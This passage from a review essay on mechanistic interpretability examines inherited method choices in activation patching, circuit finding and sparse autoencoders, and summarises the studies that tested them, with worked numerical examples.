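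However, this is not yet evidence of harmful lock-in. Sharkey is developing an alternative called parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's connection strengths instead of its activations. He says it is not yet scalable or robust enough to show convincingly that it solves the problems of current methods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that philosophers could help the field examine such assumptions.

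### How separation could protect an inherited choice

A default setting can stay in use even after another group of researchers publishes a test showing that it is misleading. If that group uses different terms and publishes in a different place, researchers who use the default may not find the test when they search. They then don't cite it, so their students and reviewers don't learn about it from their papers.

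Interpretability researchers may overlook earlier work for several reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic research often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out most of the earlier work on probing. Even in a united field, researchers tend to overlook older tests. Mosbach and colleagues cite a study that found most papers researchers cite are less than five years old. Differences in terminology add to the problem, because someone who searches for "superposition" may miss a relevant paper on "entanglement". In biology, *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) also identifies differing terms as an obstacle between groups that use the same kind of simulation. It found little exchange between the groups but did not measure whether their research suffered.

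Separation can also be useful. In Zollman's simulations, limited contact sometimes prevented a good option from being abandoned after discouraging early results. This benefit depends on the groups trying different things. It does not apply when one group keeps using a method because it has not heard that another found a fault in it.

Under Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the switching cost includes the work of finding a test in an unfamiliar literature. Little of that work remains once a survey or a colleague has pointed out the test.

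Probing is the closest example of researchers repeating earlier mistakes because they had not read the older work. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that poorly designed probing experiments could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A probe's success was therefore weak evidence about what the network had learned. They responded with better baselines, and with experiments that changed a network's activations to check whether it used the information. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the linear probes and sparse autoencoders in later mechanistic work inherited many of the same weaknesses, and that recent calls to validate sparse autoencoders through interventions resemble the earlier response to probing. But they do not count how many papers left out the checks, or show that unfamiliarity with the older work was the reason. Some researchers may have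 known about the checks and skipped them to save time.

Researchers outside mechanistic interpretability may also overlook work from within it. Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, has co-written advice against using noise in activation patching since 2023. Park and Jo still used noise in a 2026 paper on editing facts, a kind of research that Nanda's guide had placed outside mechanistic interpretability. They may not have seen the advice, or they may have preferred noise because it needs no matched pairs of sentences.

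These studies make it plausible that separation has protected an inherited choice in interpretability, but none of them shows it. To show it, someone would have to trace a particular test through the literature, as Horbach and Halffman did with misidentified cell lines, and then check whether researchers with few links to the group that ran the test kept the old choice longer than those with many.

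*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) labels 181 papers on drawing insights from tables by the name each uses for its task, then measures whether papers mostly cite others that use the same name. A similar citation graph for papers on superposition and entanglement could show whether the two vocabularies still divide readers, but not whether that division has kept a faulty method in use.

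## Experiments on inherited choices in activation patching and circuit finding

Researchers have been testing inherited choices in activation patching since 2023. Some tests undermined the choice they examined, others showed that it mattered only for certain models or tasks, and one largely supported it.

### From mediation analysis to automated circuit finding

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for separating the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. If a drug lowers blood pressure partly by causing weight loss, the technique estimates how much of the drop is due to the weight loss. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied the technique to language models, with the input as the cause, the prediction as the outcome and the network's components as possible routes. Meng and colleagues followed with causal tracing in 2022.

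Wang and colleagues (2023) found a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies indirect objects. Given "After Mary and John had lunch, John gave the bill to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another. Heads called Name Movers copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads make them less likely to copy the repeated name. Two Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely.

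Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm that cuts a connection if patching it changes the metric by less than a threshold. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the GPT-2 small circuit later served as a reference for evaluating automated methods. An algorithm could therefore score well by agreeing with a circuit that was found with closely related methods.

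Each new method in this lineage had to settle the same questions, and could copy the answers:

- **Corruption:** add noise to the input, or swap in a similar prompt.
- **Replacement value:** Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its activation on a different input as the usual options. Some researchers resample from random inputs or search for a value by optimisation.
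- **Metric:** measure the effect by probability, logit difference or accuracy.
- **Reference data:** choose the inputs that supply the averages and the final scores.
- **Test model and task:** Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, included GPT-2 small because the main studies of automated circuit finding had used it. They also took their three tasks from earlier work.

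### Metrics that rank components differently

The formula for causal tracing extends to any metric m, so that a component's effect is m(patched run) − m(corrupted run). The main alternative to probability is the logit difference (LD), which is the right answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer. Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything:

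effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The invented numbers below show what happens when researchers restore three heads one at a time:

| Run | P(Mary) | P(John) | Logit difference | Effect by probability | Effect by logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 | | |
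| Corrupted | 0.03 | 0.60 | −3.00 | | |
| Head A restored | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.79 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| Head B restored | 0.005 | 0.70 | −4.94 | −0.025 | −0.32 |
| Head C restored | 0.045 | 0.90 | −3.00 | +0.015 | 0 |

Head A has the largest effect on probability, but head B has the largest effect on logit difference. The corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. Head C raises the logits of both names equally, so it gets a positive score by probability even though it doesn't help the model choose between them.

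Zhang and Nanda found a real example of head B in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, a harmful head had to score −0.027 or lower to count, and the lowest possible score was −0.03. One Negative Name Mover scored −0.022, so it didn't count, but it did when they used logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither Negative Name Mover using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

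The metric also affected where factual recall appeared to happen. Meng and colleagues had concluded that it happens at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda found that, with word swaps, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

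Meng and colleagues used probability, but Wang and colleagues were using logit difference before this comparison appeared. The teams led by Méloux and Kadu also use logit difference for indirect objects. The choice of metric clearly matters, but probability did not become the standard choice among circuit researchers.

### Noise, word swaps and groups of layers

Zhang and Nanda also changed the corruption while keeping the rest of the method fixed. When they restored feed-forward activations at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, there was a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly noticeable with word swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps.

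In the indirect-object task, corrupting words with noise identified a different set of heads than corrupting them with swaps, though all the heads belonged to the published circuit. Both methods missed most of the three Name Movers when the researchers corrupted only the repeated name, but corrupting the other two names instead revealed all three under almost every setting. The choice of words to corrupt therefore mattered more for finding these heads than the choice between noise and swaps.

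To find the reason, Zhang and Nanda measured the Name Movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. This supports the worry that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. However, noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated the effects are, since swaps produced more concentrated effects in some arithmetic tasks.

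The peak also depends on how many layers researchers restore at once. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, so a strong result for a window does not identify any one layer as the site of factual recall.

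Later researchers began to copy causal tracing before anyone had compared noise with swaps on these tasks. When the two were compared, the choice between them changed both the strength of effects and the list of heads. Most recent circuit research uses paired prompts, but some fact-tracing papers still used noise in 2026. This makes the use of noise the most plausible case of harmful lock-in in the lineage, at least where suitable pairs are easy to build.

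### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that choice on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already produced correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers using Meng and colleagues' editing method, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found a larger effect.

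Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are hard to interpret because edits succeeded at almost every layer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores varied so little at any one layer that even a useful guide would have had little to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast with the last layer. The practical conclusion still holds, because an edit's success at the traced layer is no evidence that the model stores the fact there if the edit works at nearly every layer.

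Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks. Tracing predicted success best when the task closely resembled tracing, with a noisy input and the right answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing, but only on averages over many facts, so the assumption had not been tested on individual facts. Some later practice is consistent with the new evidence. For example, Park and Jo separately measured where edits work best.

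### Patching a single direction

Researchers who suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction often patch only that direction in the activation. They inherited the assumption that if the output changes as expected, the model normally uses what they patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network in which this assumption is false.

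The network copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The output normally depends only on h₃, because h₁ has a weight of zero and h₂ is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged and uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, a route that the network does not normally use. It can therefore appear to have found where the network keeps its input when it has not.

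Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one feed-forward block to control which name's position the model acted on. Patching this direction had the intended effect, reducing the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that did not affect later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The same removal lowered that direction's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

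This could also explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit used to change facts. An edit can therefore work by activating an unused pathway, even in a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to h₃, the activation that does carry the signal. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output left only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check can reject a correct answer. They also noted that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this measure is too strict,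 because several components of a circuit contribute to a prediction and three of this strength would change it.

The reply shows that the check alone cannot settle the matter. It is still puzzling that a direction inside a block can have a large effect when replacing the whole block does almost nothing. Recent papers cite Makelov and colleagues as a warning, but this does not show that researchers now run extra checks.

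### Estimating effects instead of measuring them

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient · (new activation − old activation)

Estimating a patch's effect from the gradient treats the network as linear. If the metric were a² and a patch moved the activation a from 1 to 2, the true effect would be 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate would be 2.

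Zhang and Wang (2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the rest of the network after the patched component. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component itself. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, and correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang's correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. In the example above, this adds the missing 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The corrected scores also recovered more of the known heads in two standard circuits.

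*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared estimated effects with measured ones in five very small networks trained on a bracket-matching task. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative. On the larger Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path between the two activations. The Pythia comparison covered only six blocks and eight short texts. Replacing a whole block with its average is also a large change, and straight-line estimates are least suitable for large changes.

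Researchers knew attribution patching was approximate when they adopted it, but they didn't know where most of the error came from. Keeping it was often reasonable, because Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Their correction takes less compute, and they suggest applying it only to components that a quick reliability score flags. The correction is too recent to tell whether researchers will switch to it.

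### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

Effects vary from prompt to prompt even when they are measured exactly. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

They then tested how this affects whole circuits. They resampled each dataset's prompts with replacement 100 times and ran a standard circuit-finding method on every version. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections.

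The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Resampling may be the harsher test because a dataset redrawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated. Circuits were more consistent in GPT-2 small than in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, so results on GPT-2 small, the field's usual test model, can make the method look more reliable than it is on other models.

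The results for the instruction-tuned Llama model include several comparisons that change one setting at a time. The three tasks involve indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt.

| Setting changed | Task | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value: average → activation from paired prompt | Later year | 0.571 |
| Replacement value: average → activation from paired prompt | Subject–verb agreement | 0.960 |
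| Combining scores across prompts: sum → median | Indirect objects | 0.182 |
| Combining scores across prompts: sum → median | Subject–verb agreement | 0.840 |
| Estimate: integrated gradients → plain attribution patching | Subject–verb agreement | 0.536 |

The same setting can therefore have almost no harmful effect on one task but determine the result on another. Méloux and colleagues emphasise two lower figures, 0.086 and 0.071, but each comes from a comparison that changes two settings at once, so neither figure can be attributed to a single setting.

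For indirect objects and subject–verb agreement, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so they were poor explanations under any setting. The later-year task is more informative because six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Five of these circuits overlapped with the sixth by just 0.086 to 0.571, so similar accuracy did not mean that the methods had found the same mechanism.

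Méloux and colleagues also varied the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the noise level, and the overlap was most erratic near 0.2.

Earlier papers had tested some of these settings, but seldom reported how much resampling the data would change a circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Authors have had little time to respond. A separate audit of what researchers disclose covers several of the papers discussed here.

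### What removing a component measures

Removing a component can lower performance because the network needed what the component computed, as researchers usually conclude, or because the network is fragile at that point and any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested the second explanation on image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

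They replaced each block's output with its average and recorded the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images. They then took the change this replacement made, shuffled it across the block's channels, and applied the shuffled change at the same place. Shuffling keeps the size of the change but removes its connection with what the block computed. If both changes reduce accuracy equally, the loss is weak evidence about what the block computed.

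In the smallest MambaVision model, real removals and their shuffled versions did nearly equal damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In two other image models, some real removals did clearly more damage than their shuffled versions, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. The usual interpretation of ablation was therefore mostly wrong for single blocks in MambaVision and at least partly right in the other two models.

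Part of the contrast arises because each block matters less in MambaVision. Removing one lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in the other two models. As a share of that drop, the effect of content was similar in MambaVision and Swin-T. Kousar and Zia did not test language models, so their result is a reason to add the shuffled comparison in language-model studies, but it is not evidence that published language circuits are wrong.

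Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately. Shuffled disturbances compounded much less. Researchers who test one block at a time can therefore miss what several blocks do together.

### Whether an effect survives a change upstream

Circuit explanations often combine effects that researchers measured one at a time. If patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5, a researcher may assume that it would still add 0.5 after a change to head A, which comes earlier in the network. Ordinary patching doesn't test this. In November 2026 Kadu and colleagues did so by comparing four runs:

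T = [Y(A changed, B changed) − Y(A changed, B normal)] − [Y(A normal, B changed) − Y(A normal, B normal)]

Y is the logit difference, and T is how much B's effect shifts when A changes. Suppose changing B raises Y from 3.0 to 3.5 when A is normal, and from 2.0 to 2.51 when A is changed. B's effect grows from 0.50 to 0.51, so T is 0.01, or 2% of the original effect.

Kadu and colleagues used S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B in the GPT-2 small circuit. In the median run, T was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, though the largest shift in an individual case was 17.4%. They then registered two size limits and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. All eight templates met both limits.

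The inherited assumption therefore held up well on its best-known test circuit, after researchers had relied on it for years without testing it directly. A re-test that supports an existing choice is still useful because it can give researchers a better reason to keep it.

But the test covers only part of the mechanism. Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output themselves, so the S-Inhibition head could not affect it. In the published circuit, S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to. The result shows that the two heads' contributions to the final answer are nearly additive, but not that the Name Mover would produce the same output after an upstream change. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads had effects too close to numerical error. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory.

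### Two accounts of the same small networks

Researchers sometimes copy the model and task exactly and still disagree about the mechanism, as happened with networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. The networks received two elements and had to predict the result of combining them.

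In *A toy model of universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks use representations, which turn each element into a matrix so that combining elements becomes matrix multiplication. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues argued that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, with one fixed element.

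In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) kept the same task and architecture and found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the first account rearrange those vectors among themselves. For the rearrangements of four objects, the vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves corners onto corners. This structure connects the matrices with the discrete patterns behind the coset account.

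Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also judged explanations differently. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum can't exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Checking every input would also give a guarantee, but a good explanation should make the calculation faster. For the group of 120 elements, the program ran three times as fast with their explanation as checking all 14,400 pairs. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

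Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue for shared auditing standards. They attribute the conflict to methods that made the two results hard to compare. Neither earlier paper had tested whether its evidence was enough to show that its explanation was complete. The inherited task and architecture were not at fault, since the third paper kept both. The new standard also reveals gaps in the third explanation, which guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained on that group.

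## Experiments on inherited choices in sparse autoencoders

Circuit researchers usually treat attention heads and layers as the parts of a network, although Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single head can respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for better parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and call each pattern in an SAE's dictionary a feature. SAEs also rely on inherited choices, and since 2025 researchers have tested several of these, along with the benchmarks for comparing SAEs.

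### From vision science to language models

In the 1990s the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field explored whether the visual cortex represents an image by combining a few elements from a large set, an idea known as sparse coding. By 2011 computer vision researchers were training SAEs on images and finding features that responded to edges, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. In 2023 two groups, led by Bricken and Cunningham, trained SAEs on the activations of small language models and found features for such things as Arabic text and DNA sequences. Larger SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet followed in 2024.

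Image researchers wanted features that described images well, while interpretability researchers later wanted the features that a network itself uses. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding those features.

### The loss function and its variants

Training adjusts an SAE to minimise a number called the loss. In the 2023 version, the loss for an activation x is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), where x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

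Each d is a pattern of length 1, each f is its weight, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The term with λ penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero. Researchers who adopted this recipe inherited four choices:

- **Sparsity term:** penalise the sum of the weights.
- **Dictionary size:** fix the number of patterns before training.
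- **Target:** reconstruct the same activation that went in.
- **Scoring:** judge the finished SAE by its reconstruction error and by how few features it uses at a time.

The sparsity term has a known side effect. Suppose an activation is exactly 10 times one pattern, and λ is 2. The loss is then (10 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 9, so the SAE underestimates the weight even when it has found the right pattern. Most later variants try to avoid this:

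| Variant | Sparsity term | Dictionary size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated (2024) | Keeps the penalty, but decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TopK (2024) | Keeps only the k largest weights, with no penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| JumpReLU (2024) | Learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features | Unchanged | Unchanged |
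| BatchTopK (2024) | Keeps k weights per input on average, not exactly k | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Matryoshka (2025) | Usually the BatchTopK rule | Trains several nested sizes together | Unchanged |
| Transcoder (2024) | Keeps the penalty | Unchanged | Activations of the next layer |

Researchers had several replacements for the original sparsity term within about a year, so it was not locked in. Makhzani and Frey had published one of these, the TopK rule, by 2014. Switching was easy, and the replacements did better on the inherited scores. Researchers were slower to question the scores themselves. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that earlier work relied largely on proxy measures such as reconstruction loss, which do not necessarily show whether an SAE helps anyone understand a network.

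Researchers who download SAEs from large public collections inherit their training settings, some of which are easy to overlook. Gemma Scope offers JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope offers TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, according to Google DeepMind, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which determines its initial weights. Another group had used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

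### Comparison with random baselines

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps of image classifiers. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map with random weights, so their maps depended little on what the network had learned. Other methods passed because their maps changed.

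Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took up the idea in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Earlier tests of this kind typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many.

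When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered only three. In this artificial setting, reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the right features, and the sparsity term could greatly affect how many it found.

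Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One had random patterns that stayed fixed. Another had patterns that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, kept random weights apart from its thresholds. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with the better of two starting methods for each baseline:

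| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random patterns | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Patterns near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures how well a single feature can detect a concept such as a profession, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. On an automated measure of how easy features are to explain, the trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose patterns stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

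Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they used the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers they tested, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, although each average came from only three training runs.

The baseline that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds. Its patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Within this limit, a pattern can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could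 still align a pattern with a new direction far more closely than chance would.

The stricter baseline of fixed random patterns did much worse than the trained SAE at editing, which suggests that trained patterns capture something real. But in the probing test, it achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good probing score from one selected feature is therefore weak evidence that training found the right dictionary. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and the results support that narrower claim.

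### Different sizes and different seeds

If SAEs found a network's true features, a larger SAE should keep the features of a smaller one and add those the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

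The 43% is unsurprising in itself, since a dictionary twice as large must fill its extra entries with something. But the unmatched features do carry information that the smaller dictionary missed. When Leask and colleagues added them to the smaller SAE, its reconstruction error fell by almost 10%.

Besides filling gaps, larger dictionaries merged simple features into compound ones, which the sparsity term encourages. Suppose a network represents a blue square by adding perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions, each with weight 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single "blue square" feature needs a weight of √2 for the same reconstruction, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE can lower its penalty by learning nine combinations instead of six basic features.

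To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the patterns of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the patterns, but a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task.

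Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if their patterns and their encoder weights each had a similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With nine smaller SAEs on another model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

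The choice of sparsity term affected these results. SAEs with the original penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues, who used the original penalty and smaller dictionaries, found matches for 94% of features between SAEs of the same size. Replacing the penalty improved reconstruction but somewhat reduced consistency across seeds, which the usual scores did not measure.

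The seed may affect individual dictionary features more than the dictionary as a whole. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds contribute most to reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them nevertheless covered similar regions of activation space in each run, even though the individual features differed. Researchers can therefore mostly ignore the seed if they only need a good reconstruction, but not if they build a theory around a single unstable feature.

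### Simple baselines in probing

Even an incomplete dictionary could be useful if its features made concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations using five standard methods, including logistic regression, and trained other probes on selected SAE features.

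They wanted to know whether a researcher who already has the standard methods gains anything by adding SAEs. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

With plenty of data, this procedure selected an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activations. But SAE probes gave no average improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed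 from the training texts, for instance when they were in another language.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs of this kind as a general replacement for ordinary probes. The baselines took little compute, were already familiar and performed at least as well, so the effort of switching methods is not a reason to prefer SAEs. The features could still be meaningful. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so probes on the original have an advantage even if the SAE has found real concepts.

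### Features that miss their own concept

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are all about watermelons, the researchers call it a watermelon feature. They cannot tell from these texts how often the feature fails to activate when a watermelon appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this by asking a language model to write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

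They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million, and kept 2,061 that were common enough and did not depend on long passages. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Among these well-explained features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 failed to activate on at least four out of five similar texts.

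To check whether the new texts were really similar to the known examples, Tian and colleagues mixed texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, and asked people to compare them with the examples without saying which were which. The judges rated 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the activating texts. In most cases, then, the feature had failed to activate on a text that a person would expect to activate it.

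Another cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that begin with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because the SAE has a separate elephant feature, and using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. A safety researcher who relied on a "harmful request" feature could miss harmful requests for the same reason.

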